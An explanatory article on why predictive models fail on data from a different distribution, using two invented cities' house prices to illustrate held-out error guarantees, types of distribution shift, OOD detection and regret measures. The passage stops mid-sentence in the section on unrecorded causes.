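# Generalization of predictive models to data from a different distribution

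## What a score on held-out data promises

A predictive model uses recorded facts about a case to estimate something not yet recorded, such as a house's sale price. Developers fit the model to past cases, and it generalizes if it stays accurate on new ones. Sometimes the new cases come from the same source as the old ones, such as other houses in the same city. Often they come from another city, another hospital or a later year, and accuracy can then fall far below what the developers measured. Researchers call staying accurate on cases from a different source out-of-distribution generalization. Generalization within one source has a mathematical guarantee, and the conditions of that guarantee show fairly exactly what goes wrong when the source changes.

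Machine learning relies heavily on this guarantee. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, traces the field to one simple trick, splitting data into a training set and a test set. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes scores on shared test data as the field's dominant way of judging models, now spreading into the empirical sciences.

### Features, outcomes and the distribution behind them

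The recorded facts about a case are its features, X, and the quantity to predict is the outcome, Y. In supervised learning, the developer has a training set of examples that contain both, and an algorithm searches a family of functions for one, f, whose predictions f(X) are close to the outcomes. The developer defines "close" by choosing a loss function, which assigns each pair of prediction and outcome a number measuring how bad the error is. For house prices, the loss might be the gap in thousands of dollars, the square of that gap, or 1 when the prediction is more than 10% off and 0 otherwise. The average of that 0-or-1 loss is the share of houses for which the prediction is more than 10% off.

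Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the function with the lowest average loss on the training set. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) distinguishes the empirical risk, which is the average loss on a sample, from the risk, which is the expected loss over the whole population behind the sample. The risk is what matters to users of the model, but it can't be computed without data on the whole population, which nobody has.

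Mathematically, the population is a probability distribution, P(X,Y), which gives the probability of every combination of features and outcome, such as an 80 m² home with a particular price. Learning theory usually assumes that every example, in training and afterwards, is drawn independently from this one distribution. Such examples are called i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed. In the textbook's example, an i.i.d. sample of American voters would come from repeatedly picking one eligible voter uniformly at random. Real sampling rarely works this way, because people decline to answer and populations change over time. For spoken English sentences, it is hard even to say what a random sample would be.

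Error on the training set is a poor estimate of the risk. A model that stored every training house with its price would score perfectly on that set and be useless for any other house. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, says that high accuracy on the training set "means nothing". Developers therefore keep some examples out of training, the held-out data, and measure the error on those. The practice goes back to the early days of character recognition. Woody Bledsoe, who may have been the first to try it, had characters from 50 writers. He trained on 40 of the writers, tested on the other 10, and got about 60% of the test characters wrong.

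### Two invented cities

Take two cities, A and B, both invented. In each of them a house sells for

price = (1.5 + L) × floor area

with the price in thousands of dollars and the area in square metres. The 1.5 stands for the building. L is the value of the land per square metre of floor area. It varies from house to house, regardless of the size of the house, and nobody records it: the dataset has a column for floor area, a column for price, and nothing else. Floor areas run from 60 to 140 m² in both cities. L averages 1.5 in city A and 4.5 in city B, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each.

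A developer trains a model in A, where a square metre costs 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 on average, so the model learns price = 3 × area. With a thousand training houses, a least-squares line through the origin comes within about 0.02 of that slope. For a 100 m² home the model predicts 300, or $300,000. Actual prices of such homes vary around 300 with a standard deviation of 0.3 × 100 = 30, because land values vary and the model has no data on them. No model using floor area alone could achieve a typical error below 30 for these homes in A.

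Now someone uses the model in B. It still predicts 300 for the 100 m² home, but the average price of such a home in B is (1.5 + 4.5) × 100 = 600, so the typical error rises from about 30 to about 300. B is no harder to predict than A, since a model trained there would learn price = 6 × area and have the same typical error of about 30.

Prices in real cities are much less regular than in these two. In a regression on Boston sales in *Intro to geospatial machine learning, Part 1*, living area alone accounts for only about 13% of the variation in price.

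### The guarantee, worked through in city A

The loss is 1 if the sale price differs from the prediction by more than 10% of the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In A, this 10% margin is one standard deviation for homes of every size (30 for a 100 m² home). If land values follow a bell curve, about 32% of the houses in A fall outside the margin, so the model's true error under this loss is about 32%. The developer doesn't know this error and has to estimate it from, say, 1,000 held-out houses.

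How far off can the estimate be? The standard tool is an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives it for a sum of independent variables, each with a known range. For an average of n losses between 0 and 1 it becomes

P(|measured error − true error| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)), which is 0.043 when n = 1,000. With 95% confidence, then, the measured share of badly priced houses lies within about 4.3 percentage points of the true share. The developer might well measure 30% or 34%, but a measurement of 20% would be almost impossible.

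The inequality holds for a distribution of any shape and any kind of model f, from a straight line to an enormous neural network. Because it is so general, the margin it gives is somewhat loose. The central limit theorem, an approximation for large samples, would put the margin here nearer 0.03. Halving the margin takes four times as many houses. For a margin of 0.01, Dive into Deep Learning calculates that 10,000 examples are needed in the worst case by the central limit theorem, and about 15,000 by a one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality. The two-sided form above requires about 18,400.

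### What the guarantee needs

Lecture slides from ISTA, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, attach two conditions to the test error: the test examples are independent draws from the distribution, and the choice of f did not depend on them. "Otherwise? Things might go wrong..." A further condition hides in the phrase "true error", which means expected error under P(X,Y) and under nothing else. Notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison write it out, assuming one unknown but fixed distribution behind both the training examples and the future ones. For the houses, then, the guarantee needs:

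- a fixed model, which the developer settled on before looking at the held-out houses;
- held-out houses that are independent draws;
- future houses that come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

The bound fails on the training set because the algorithm used those same houses to pick f. As MLweb's *My first error bound (and why it is useless)* explains, the bound holds for a function fixed in advance and guarantees nothing about the one that training returns. Held-out data lose their value in the same way if the developer keeps going back to them. Scoring 20 models does little harm if all were chosen beforehand, since a margin that covers all 20 at once is 0.058 instead of 0.043. Choosing each new model based on earlier scores does more harm. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* shows this with k predictors that guess at random on a yes-or-no question. The developer keeps those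 that beat a coin toss on the held-out data and takes a majority vote among them. The vote is still a random guess, but its measured error can fall below one half by an amount that grows like √(k/n). For predictors chosen beforehand, the gap between measured and true error grows no faster than √(log k / n).

Results in practice have been better than this worst case. Researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that the field had reused for years. Models that did better on the old test sets also did better on the new ones.

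Held-out examples can easily fail to be independent. Suppose the 1,000 held-out houses stand on 20 streets, 50 to a street, and all the houses on a street share one value of L. Whether the model prices a house badly depends only on L, so it gets all 50 houses on a street right or all 50 wrong. The 1,000 houses then provide only as much information as 20 independent ones, and the margin is 0.30. Similar houses can also end up on both sides of the split. In an MIT lecture on out-of-distribution generalization, Beery warned that off-the-shelf tools split data at random, which puts examples close together in space or time in both the training and test sets and often leads to "very falsely high expectations". Bledsoe's split was by writer rather than by character, so each person's handwriting stayed on one side.

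Developers can meet the same-distribution assumption by mixing data from different sources before splitting it into training and test sets. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has been used to test models for more than two decades. In the original data, the training digits came from employees of the American Census Bureau and the test digits from high school students. The makers of MNIST shuffled the two groups together and split them again. The new training and test digits came from one distribution, as the theory requires, but a score on MNIST does not measure how well a model trained on the employees' handwriting would read the students'.

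Beery told her class that the assumption of equal training and test distributions is "never true" outside the laboratory. The claim is strong, but the rebuilt image benchmarks lend it some support. The researchers who rebuilt them followed the original procedure as closely as they could, and every model still lost substantial accuracy on the new images.

### Where city B breaks it

The developer chose price = 3 × area before seeing any houses from B, so the model was fixed. The 1,000 held-out houses were drawn independently from A. The only condition that fails is that the new houses must come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, because houses with the same floor area have different prices in B than in A.

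Under the 10% loss, the predictions fail for almost every house in B. For its prediction to fall within the permitted gap, a house there would need an L of 1.8 or less, which is nine standard deviations below the city's average. The developer measures an error of about 32%, and the guarantee allows for 4.3 points either way, but the error in B is practically 100%. This does not contradict the inequality, which concerned only the error in A, and the held-out score estimated that error well.

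More data from A would not help the developer predict prices in B. A million held-out houses would shrink the margin around the same 32% to 0.0014. A million training houses would bring the slope even closer to 3, but the correct slope for B is 6. Each extra house is evidence only about land values in A, where land is worth 1.5 per square metre of floor area. The developer could not detect the problem from the features either, because floor areas in B look just like those in A. A single sale in B, of a 100 m² home at about 600, would be more informative about prices there than a million more houses from A.

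*No Free Dessert in Machine Learning* distinguishes generalization from seen to unseen data, which the held-out score measures, from generalization from training to application, which people usually want. It argues that the second kind requires its own assumptions. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* likewise says that generalization in the sense of learning theory is "about doing well on more data from the same source".

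### Why this is not overfitting

People tend to call any model that disappoints in use overfitted. For the model in city B the word is wrong. A model overfits when it matches accidents of its training examples, and therefore does much better on them than on fresh examples from the same distribution. The standard bookkeeping is

risk = empirical risk + (risk − empirical risk)

where the empirical risk is the training error and the bracket is the generalization gap. Overfitting means a large gap. Every term in the equation refers to a single distribution, and in this case that is city A.

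Compare price = 3 × area with the lookup table that stores every training house. Suppose the table returns 300, the average price in A, for any house it does not contain. If floor areas spread evenly between 60 and 140 m², the shares of houses with a price more than 10% away from the prediction are roughly these:

| Model | Training houses in A | Held-out houses in A | Houses in B |
|---|---|---|---|
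| Lookup table | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| Price = 3 × area | 32% | 32% | 100% |

The lookup table's error on the held-out houses shows at once that it has overfit. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) builds a formal test on this kind of comparison. If a model does not overfit, two sample averages should both be close to its true error, and therefore to each other, so a large difference between them is a sign of overfitting. The price model would pass this test, and correctly so, because its generalization gap in A is practically zero.

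The usual remedies for overfitting would not help the price model, which has one parameter and no gap between its error on the training houses and its error on fresh houses in A. A developer can choose a simpler family of functions, penalize large parameter values, stop training once the held-out error starts to rise, or collect more training houses, but all of these work by narrowing that gap.

Stronger results in statistical learning theory bound the gap for every function in a family at once, so even the training error becomes informative. These bounds are often too loose to use. According to Dive into Deep Learning, such guarantees for deep neural networks might require trillions of examples when thousands work well in practice. Tighter bounds would be useful, but they would still apply only to the error in city A.

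## What "out-of-distribution" means

Training data come from a source distribution, P, and the new data on which the model is used come from a target distribution, Q. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition, in which new data are in-distribution when P(X,Y) = Q(X,Y) and out-of-distribution (OOD) when the two differ.

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal of OOD generalization as finding the function with the lowest expected loss under Q when the training examples come from P. According to the survey, nobody can do this for every Q, because Q may bear no resemblance to P, and it is hard for one model to handle even all the manageable differences. Any serious attempt therefore starts by restricting how Q may differ from P. Part of Arjovsky's thesis, *Out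 of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), examines which assumptions about that difference are reasonable and what guarantees they could provide.

By this definition, city B is out-of-distribution for a model trained in A, because homes of the same size have different prices there. If the average land value in A rises from 1.50 to 1.51 next year, then P and Q differ, and every house sold in A that year is out-of-distribution too, even though the model's typical error for a 100 m² home rises only from 30 to 30.02. P and Q are almost never exactly equal when a model is used, so a difference between them is not by itself a reason to worry.

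The term also doesn't specify what has changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this ambiguity in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. An "OOD" test there may change the agent's starting point, its observations, how its surroundings react, or the rewards. Wibowo and colleagues ask researchers who call a method robust to specify which change they tested, because success under one change is not evidence of success under the others.

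### Data do not come with a distribution attached

The definition assumes P and Q are known, but a developer has only rows of floor areas and prices. In an online exchange with fellow AI safety researcher Rohin Shah about this difficulty, Evan Hubinger argued that for any training set, any new example outside it, and any probability, there is a distribution that could have produced the training set and that gives the new example that probability. No test on the example can therefore settle whether it came from the same distribution.

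Training data may not be enough to determine whether a new house is out-of-distribution, because they can fit two distributions almost equally well. Suppose we have 1,000 training houses, and a 100 m² home then sells for 600. If the training houses were drawn from city A, that price requires a land value ten standard deviations above the average, so the new house almost certainly comes from a different distribution. But they may have been drawn from a larger region where one house in 10,000 is as expensive as those in B, which would make the new house a rare draw from the same distribution. A sample of 1,000 from that region contains no such house about 90% of the time, so the training data fit the region almost as well as they fit A. Someone who already knows how land values vary in A could rule out the larger region, but the 1,000 rows don't contain that knowledge.

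Shah agreed that datasets don't come with a "true distribution" and that nobody can supply one afterwards. He thought the point unimportant for data that really are i.i.d., and he recognized Hubinger's argument as the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no learning algorithm is better than the others across all conceivable distributions. Hubinger accepted this, but also held that i.i.d. data give real guarantees, such as letting a developer infer future error from held-out error.

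A developer can have that guarantee without knowing the distribution. If she picks 1,000 sales at random from a list, those sales and the rest of the list are alike in the required sense, whatever the list contains. They match because she picked at random, and inspecting the houses could not replace that step.

Hubinger and Shah then discussed which of three datasets need to match: the training data, the validation data (held-out examples), and the data the model receives in deployment. Hubinger suggested that the guarantee requires a match only between validation and deployment. Shah replied that developers still want training data from the same distribution because this makes validation performance high. He concluded that the match between training and validation matters for capabilities, while the match between validation and deployment matters for safety, and Hubinger agreed.

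The price model illustrates both halves. One developer trains it in A and validates it on 1,000 random sales from B. She measures an error of almost 100% under the 10% loss, which is what she would get in B, so she doesn't use it. Another developer trains and validates the same model in A, measures an error of 32%, and uses it in B without knowing that its error there is almost 100%.

### Putting both cities in the training set

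Pooling sales from A and B does not solve the problem if the developer does not record the city. Suppose the pooled data contain equal numbers of sales from each. Half of the 100 m² homes then sell for around 300 and half for around 600. Under squared error, the best prediction is their mean, 450, which is on average 150 too high in A and 150 too low in B. The average squared error is 150² + 30² = 23,400, so the typical error is about 153. If land values are normally distributed, only about one in 4,000 of these homes sells within 10% of the prediction.

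The training, held-out and future houses all come from the same mixture, so the held-out error accurately estimates the future error. By the definition, City B is now in-distribution, although the model is still useless there.

If the developer adds a column with the name of the city, a model can learn to predict 300 for a 100 m² home in A and 600 for one in B, with a typical error of 30 in each city. The model without city names predicts 450 for a home of that size in any city, including a new one, C. If land prices in C average 3.0, the home sells for about 450 and this model happens to be right. If they average 7.5, the home sells for about 900 and the model is off by 450. The model with city names has learned nothing about the name "C", so its prediction depends on how the software treats an unknown entry.

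Whether city C is out-of-distribution depends on the sampling frame, the list from which someone picks cases at random. A list of houses in cities A and B contains no house in C, so C is out-of-distribution relative to that list. But if a developer picks cities at random from a list of all the cities in the country, which includes C, then trains a model on some and tests it on others, her test error gives some information about the model's error in C.

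The guarantee then depends on the number of cities instead of the number of houses, just as it depended on the number of streets when all the houses on a street shared one land value. With 20 randomly chosen test cities the margin is again 0.30, and with two it is 0.96, almost the full width of the scale from 0 to 1.

Two of the ten datasets in the benchmark *WILDS* (2020) have this structure. One contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and the other contains Python code from public repositories. Both datasets assign whole cameras or whole repositories at random to the training or test set, so a new camera is roughly interchangeable with the old ones. Even so, a standard model scored 47.0 out of 100 on unseen photographs from its training cameras and 31.0 on photographs from new cameras. In the code dataset, accuracy at completing method and class names fell from 75.4% on unseen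 code from the training repositories to 67.9% on code from new ones. The photographs from new cameras are in-distribution if the distribution covers all the cameras, but out-of-distribution if it covers only photographs from the training cameras. A developer who tested the model on random held-out photographs from the training cameras would have expected a score of about 47 on the new cameras too.

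So "this model works in-distribution" is an incomplete claim until someone says what was on the list.

### New values, new proportions, new outcomes

People use "out-of-distribution" for several largely unrelated situations. In one, the features take values that the source could not have produced. A distribution's support is the set of values it can produce, and for floor area in A this is 60 to 140 m². A villa of 300 m² lies outside it. The model predicts 3 × 300 = 900, which is right on average in the invented city because the price formula holds for every size. In a real city, large villas may well follow another pattern, and training data that stop at 140 m² contain no evidence about whether they do.

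The features can also take the same values as in training but in different proportions. For example, nearly all the homes in one district of A might be small, with the same land values as elsewhere. This is covariate shift, and the price model needs no correction because it already predicts the right average price for every size.

In city B, houses come in the same sizes and proportions as in the training data, but the same sizes go with different prices. This is conditional shift, and the model fails completely here. Reading "out" as "beyond the range of the training data" is misleading for both the villa and city B. The model predicts the villa's price well even though the villa is outside that range, and its predictions for city B are terrible even though the houses there are within it.

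The classification also depends on which columns the dataset has. If there is no city column, a house in B has features like those of the training houses in A but a different price. Adding a city column puts the same house outside the support of the training data, because every training example has the value "A" in that column.

### Detecting a foreign case is a different task

OOD detection means flagging inputs that come from a different distribution, perhaps so that a person can handle them, whereas OOD generalization requires a model to answer correctly on those inputs. For example, if a scan comes from a hospital absent from the training data, a detector should flag it, and a model that generalizes should read it correctly.

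Most detectors rely on a classifier trained only on source data. Some measure how far the classifier's internal features for an input are from those of the training examples, and others measure how uncertain the classifier is about its answer. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither quantity directly indicates which distribution the input came from. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs may be quite confident about an airplane if the airplane has a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs.

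In one experiment, researchers trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A widely used distance-based detector scored 0.537 at flagging the dogs as unfamiliar, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the two overlapped in its internal representation. The researchers also gave a detector an unfair advantage by training it directly on both familiar and unfamiliar images, using features from networks trained on the ImageNet dataset. Even this detector could not cleanly separate the two kinds of images on the harder datasets.

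They call the approach "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix". That is harsh, given that some of these detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks, but the example of the two cities supports it. A detector that works from floor area would not flag the houses in B, but it would flag the 300 m² villa in A, which the model prices correctly. The villa could also be an ordinary outlier, since any source can produce an occasional strange case without having shifted.

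### Is a new point inside or outside the data?

Many researchers think of the question geometrically. In this view, a model interpolates between its training examples and does badly when it has to extrapolate beyond them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that a common definition of these words has odd consequences. Under this definition, a model interpolates when the new point lies in the convex hull of the training points, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. If floor area is the only feature, the hull is the interval from the smallest training house to the largest. With two features, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

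With more features, a new point becomes very unlikely to fall inside the hull. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a theorem by Bárány and Füredi puts the number of training points needed for the hull to contain a new one at about 2^(d/2)/d, or about 11 trillion for 100 features. Intuitively, a point lies inside the hull only if it is unremarkable in every direction, and with a hundred features, almost every point is extreme in some combination of them.

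The same is true of real images. Balestriero and his co-authors passed ImageNet pictures through a trained network and kept only some of its 512 features. With 10 features, 90% of the test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images. With 20 features, 26% did, and with 30, only 1% did. These were ordinary test images, the kind networks do very well on. Balestriero and his co-authors concluded that deployed models practically always extrapolate, and that being outside the hull does not indicate bad performance.

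*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already used the same definition and noted that data with many intrinsic dimensions require extrapolation even in the i.i.d. case. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) had also called the hull "ultimately useless" when there are more features than examples.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, defended the older view. He studied networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, and used a second network to compress the activity of the 128 units in the last layer before the decision. He could reduce it to eight numbers, sometimes four, without hurting accuracy. In this compressed space, the great majority of test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images.

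Both results can be right because they use different coordinates. Suppose a new point lies between two training points on a curved line. It is between them when measured along the curve, but in the surrounding plane it is outside their hull, which is the straight segment joining them. Balestriero et al. anticipated the appeal to hidden low-dimensional structure and replied that it does not help, because data on a single curved line can still need exponentially many examples to fill the hull in the surrounding space. That is true, but it gives no reason to use the surrounding space's coordinates instead of the curve's.

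The two sides agree more than their titles suggest about whether the hull predicts accuracy. Bonnasse-Gahot also found it a poor guide, and got better predictions from measures of how close a test image is to training images. He tested simple networks on two small image collections, so his results do not settle the question for larger models. Neither measure would help with the price model, because every house in B falls inside the interval, close to houses from A.

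### Seven hundred tests on materials

Researchers often create an OOD test by removing a category that seems important to them. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) examined how hard such tests are. They ran over 700 of them on three large databases of computed material properties, mainly predicting formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. In each test, they trained on all but one group of materials, such as everything containing magnesium or every crystal with a certain symmetry, and then made predictions for that group.

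Most of these tests were easy. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average. In one database, a graph neural network scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tests that left out a chemical element. XGBoost, a much simpler method based on decision trees, scored above 0.95 in 68% of them. The poor scores came mostly from tests that left out one of a few nonmetals, especially hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

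To explain the pattern, they distinguished two meanings of OOD. A test set is statistically OOD if some attribute has a different distribution than in training, which was true of every test by construction. It is representationally OOD if its materials lie outside the region of the model's feature space that the training data cover. They measured coverage by projecting this space onto a plane and estimating the density of training data around each test material. A material counted as outside if this density fell below a fixed threshold.

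With magnesium left out of training, 76% of the test materials were still inside the covered region. With oxygen left out, 87% were outside, and R² was close to 0 for those materials but above 0.9 for the few inside. Another of the tests involved training on simpler structures and predicting those with five or more elements. Success on this test had been cited elsewhere as evidence of an emergent ability in deep learning, but 92% of the test structures were inside the covered region by this measure.

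The projection calls for some caution. Balestriero and colleagues tried eight ways of projecting high-dimensional data onto a plane. All of them lost the information about which points lie inside the hull, and they tended to make points look as if they were inside it. The materials study used a different projection method and measured density instead of using a hull, so the criticism does not apply to it directly. Its predictions were also more accurate on average in denser regions, although some materials there had large errors.

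In the materials tests, more data and longer training steadily lowered the error when most of the test materials were inside the covered region. Outside it, they helped little or increased the error. This is the most surprising result, because developers have come to expect steady improvement from scaling. For hydrogen compounds in the largest database, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million structures made the error about five times as large, because the predictions drifted further upwards. For fluorine compounds in another database, going from 100 to 100,000 structures made bad predictions worse.

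More houses from A did not help in B either, but for a different reason. The energies in these databases are all calculated from composition and structure in the same way, so a model that has seen similar materials has seen relevant answers. In B, a home of a given size has a different price than it would in A. Good coverage of the features is reassuring only if the same features still go with the same outcomes, and a density map of the features doesn't show whether they do.

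The failures were also only partial. Predictions for oxygen compounds were systematically too high, but they correlated at 0.9 with the correct values, so the model could still rank these compounds quite well. Whether that counts as generalizing depends on whether the user needs accurate values or only a ranking.

### What counts as success

The obvious measure is the change in error between source and target. If a model's typical error is 30 on the source and 300 on the target, its error has grown tenfold. The change in error depends on both how badly the model fits the target and how hard the target is for any model.

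*WILDS* illustrates the problem with a task in which a model has to find heads of wheat in photographs of fields. The training fields are in Europe and the test fields are in North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes individual heads harder to distinguish. If the North American fields are harder, accuracy would drop there even for a model trained on North American fields, so the shift would not explain the whole drop. Comparing two models on the same North American test fields, one trained on European fields and one on North American fields, separates the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the test fields.

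Relative regret makes this comparison into a number:

relative regret = (error of the source model on Q) ÷ (lowest error on Q within the same class of models) − 1

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) use this measure in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a study of 172 pairs of source and target distributions. A value of 0 means that no model of the same class could have had a lower error on the target, and a value of 1 means that the error was twice the lowest attainable.

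For a 100 m² home in B, the model from A predicts 300 less than the mean price, and prices vary around that mean with a standard deviation of 30. The model's expected squared error is therefore 300² + 30² = 90,900. The best function of floor area predicts 600 and has an expected squared error of 30² = 900. The relative regret is 90,900 / 900 − 1 = 100.

Two more invented cities show how misleading the raw change in error can be. In the "erratic" city, land averages 1.5, as in A, but varies three times as much. In the "calm" city, land averages 1.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The table gives the model's squared errors for a 100 m² home. In A, the squared error for that home is 900.

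| Target | Error of the model from A | Lowest attainable error | Change from A | Relative regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City B | 90,900 | 900 | +90,000 | 100 |
| Erratic city | 8,100 | 8,100 | +7,200 | 0 |
| Calm city | 800 | 400 | −100 | 1 |

The model's error in the erratic city is nine times its error in A, but no model could do better there. In the calm city its error is lower than in A, so a developer who looked only at the raw error would think it was doing well, even though a model trained in that city would have half the error.

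The distinction also affects which model a developer should choose. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give a small example with two distributions. Under the first the outcome is always 0.1, and under the second it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The developer must predict either 0.3 or 0.6 for both. The squared errors are:

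| Prediction | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The prediction 0.6 has a smaller worst-case error than 0.3 (0.26 versus 0.29). But 0.25 of both errors in the second column comes from randomness that no prediction could remove. Agarwal and Zhang therefore subtract the lower error in each column from both errors in that column, which gives the plain regret. The prediction 0.3 is never more than 0.03 worse than the alternative, while 0.6 is 0.21 worse in the first distribution.

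Minimizing the worst regret can also lead to a poor choice. In one example, it favours a function with an error of 0.9 on one distribution over a function with an error of 0.4, for a negligible gain on the other distribution.

Regret also depends on the class of models. If the dataset recorded land values, the lowest attainable error in B would be zero and the ratio would have no finite value. A model with zero regret may still not be useful. In the erratic city, such a model is typically off by $90,000 on a $300,000 home, and a buyer who relies on it loses the same amount whether or not a better model exists.

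The measure also requires outcomes from the target, usually many of them, to estimate how well a model trained there would do. *WILDS* never had enough target data to train on the target alone, so where possible it used a model trained on a mixture of source and target. This is a reasonable substitute when one function can fit both. No single function can fit both cities unless the data include the city's name. The mixed model has an error of 23,400 in B, compared with 900 for a model trained on B alone, so the regret of the model from A would appear to be about 3 instead of 100.

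## The ways two distributions can differ

Relative regret measures how much a shift reduces a model's performance, but it doesn't identify what changed between the source and the target. The remedy depends on what changed. A developer can correct for some changes with the data she already has, but must collect new data for others.

The usual classification starts from an identity in probability. The share of all sales that are 100 m² homes sold for 300 equals the share of 100 m² homes, multiplied by the share of those homes that sell for 300. It also equals the share of homes that sell for 300, multiplied by the share of those that measure 100 m². In general,

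P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

where P(Y|X) is the distribution of the outcome among cases with given features, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of the features among cases with a given outcome. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, classifies shifts by which of these factors changes.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same, as in the district of A where nearly all the homes are small. ("Covariate" is another word for feature.)

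In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. This is more natural when the outcome produces the features, as in Michel's example of a doctor diagnosing an illness from its symptoms. House prices don't fit well, because size affects price and not the other way round. A better housing example would be a model that uses an inspector's test to predict whether a house has termites. Another city may have far fewer infested houses, while an infested house is just as likely to test positive there.

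In conditional shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same features go with different outcomes, as in city B. Michel calls this concept shift and requires P(X) to stay the same, which it does between A and B. Other researchers use the term for any change in P(Y|X), since real shifts usually change both factors. Without further restrictions, a conditional shift can be arbitrarily bad. Michel points out that for a yes-or-no outcome, every probability p could become 1 − p in the target distribution, making the two tasks "directly at odds with each other".

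The distribution of prices also changes between A and B, but this is not label shift, because P(X|Y) changes too. A home that sells for 360 measures about 120 m² in A and just over 60 m² in B.

### The same test in a city with fewer termites

Label shift leaves P(X|Y) alone, but it does change P(Y|X). Suppose the termite test has a sensitivity of 90%, so it is positive for 90% of infested houses, and a specificity of 90%, so it is negative for 90% of sound ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a house with a positive test has termites:

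P(termites | positive) = P(positive | termites) × P(termites) / P(positive)

In the first city, 10% of houses have termites. Of 1,000 houses, 100 are infested, and 90 of these test positive. Of the 900 uninfested houses, 90 also test positive, so a positive result is right 50% of the time. In the second city, only 1% of houses have termites. Of 1,000 houses, 10 are infested, and 9 of these test positive, along with 99 of the 990 uninfested houses. A positive result is right in 9 cases out of 108, or about 8% of the time.

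The test works equally well in both cities, but a model that reports a 50% risk after every positive result overstates the risk in the second city by a factor of about six. So a label shift is usually also a conditional shift in the broad sense.

This kind of conditional shift is easy to correct. The odds that a house is infested fall from 1 to 9 in the first city to 1 to 99 in the second, a factor of 11. Dividing the model's odds after a positive test by the same factor changes them from 1 to 1 to 1 to 11, which gives the correct probability of 8%. The developer doesn't need to know which houses in the second city have termites. With prevalence π, the share of positive tests is 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), so if 10.8% of tests are positive, she can solve for π and get 1%.

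She does have to assume that the test works the same way in both cities. If the second city had no termites, and a damp climate raised the false alarm rate from 10% to 10.8%, the share of positive tests would be the same. With only the test results, she couldn't tell the two situations apart.

### Reweighting the old data

Covariate shift also has a standard correction. In a toy example separate from cities A and B, a model's average error is $20,000 on small homes and $50,000 on large ones. In the source, 80% of homes are small, so the average error is 0.8 × $20,000 + 0.2 × $50,000 = $26,000. In the target, only 20% are small. If the errors within each size group stay the same, the average error will be 0.2 × $20,000 + 0.8 × $50,000 = $44,000.

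The developer can calculate this without a single price from the target. She counts each small home in her held-out data with a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each large home with a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. In general, if R(x) is the model's average loss on cases with features x, then

error on Q = Σ q(x) R(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × R(x)

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of x in the source and the target. The expression on the right is an average over the source, with each case weighted by q(x)/p(x). Under covariate shift R(x) is the same in both places, because the model makes the same prediction for x and the outcomes follow the same distribution. Michel credits this method, importance weighting, to a paper that Shimodaira published in 2000.

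Developers can use the same weights in training, which helps when no function in the chosen family fits everywhere. Suppose large homes cost less per square metre than small ones, but the developer fits a single price per square metre. Her estimate will mostly reflect the small homes, because the source has many of them. Weighting makes it mostly reflect the large homes, as it should for a target full of large homes. If the model is already right for every size, as price = 3 × area is in A, the weights can only add noise. In the toy case, 1,000 weighted homes give about as much information as 308 unweighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw².

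Importance weighting fails outside the source's support, where p(x) is zero. City A has no 300 m² villas, so the developer has nothing to weight. It also works badly where p(x) is close to zero. If one in 10,000 training homes is larger than 200 m², but half the target homes are, each of those training homes gets a weight of 5,000, and a few sales determine the result.

Reweighting fails under conditional shift for another reason. Floor areas have the same distribution in A and B, so q(x)/p(x) is 1 for every house and the weights change nothing. The developer would get the same model as before and still expect it to do as well in B as in A.

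### How a fixed mechanism leads to a conditional shift

The same features can go with different outcomes in two places even when outcomes are determined in the same way in both. Prices in A and B follow the same formula, and only the unrecorded land values differ.

Let C be a cause of the outcome that nobody recorded. By the rules of probability,

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, C = c) × P(C = c|X)

with the sum running over all values c. The first factor is the mechanism, the way the outcome depends on all its causes. The second is how common each value of C is among cases with features X. P(Y|X) is therefore an average over the unrecorded cause, and it can change even if the mechanism is exactly the same. In the two cities C is the land value L, and averaging the price formula over it gives

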